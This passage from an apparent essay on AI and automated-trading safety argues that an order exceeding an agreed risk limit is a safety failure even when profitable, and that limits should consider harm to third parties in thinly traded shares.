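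The words "exceeding the acceptable level" make the broader use of "safety" more reasonable than it first appears. If the imbalance model buys 300 shares and their price falls, its owner has lost money on a risk they chose to take, which is a performance problem. Buying 1,000 shares fails the safety requirement even if their price rises and the model makes a profit. Safety in this sense means staying within the risks that people agreed to, so not every bad investment counts as an accident.

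The limit may also affect people who did not agree to it. A firm will naturally set its limit by what it can afford to lose. Citigroup could easily afford $48 million, but some investors elsewhere in Europe, who had no say in the bank's controls, probably sold shares at artificially low prices that morning. AIST's definition of safety includes harm to third parties, so a firm that follows it should also consider how far an order could move the market, and set a lower limit for shares that few people trade.
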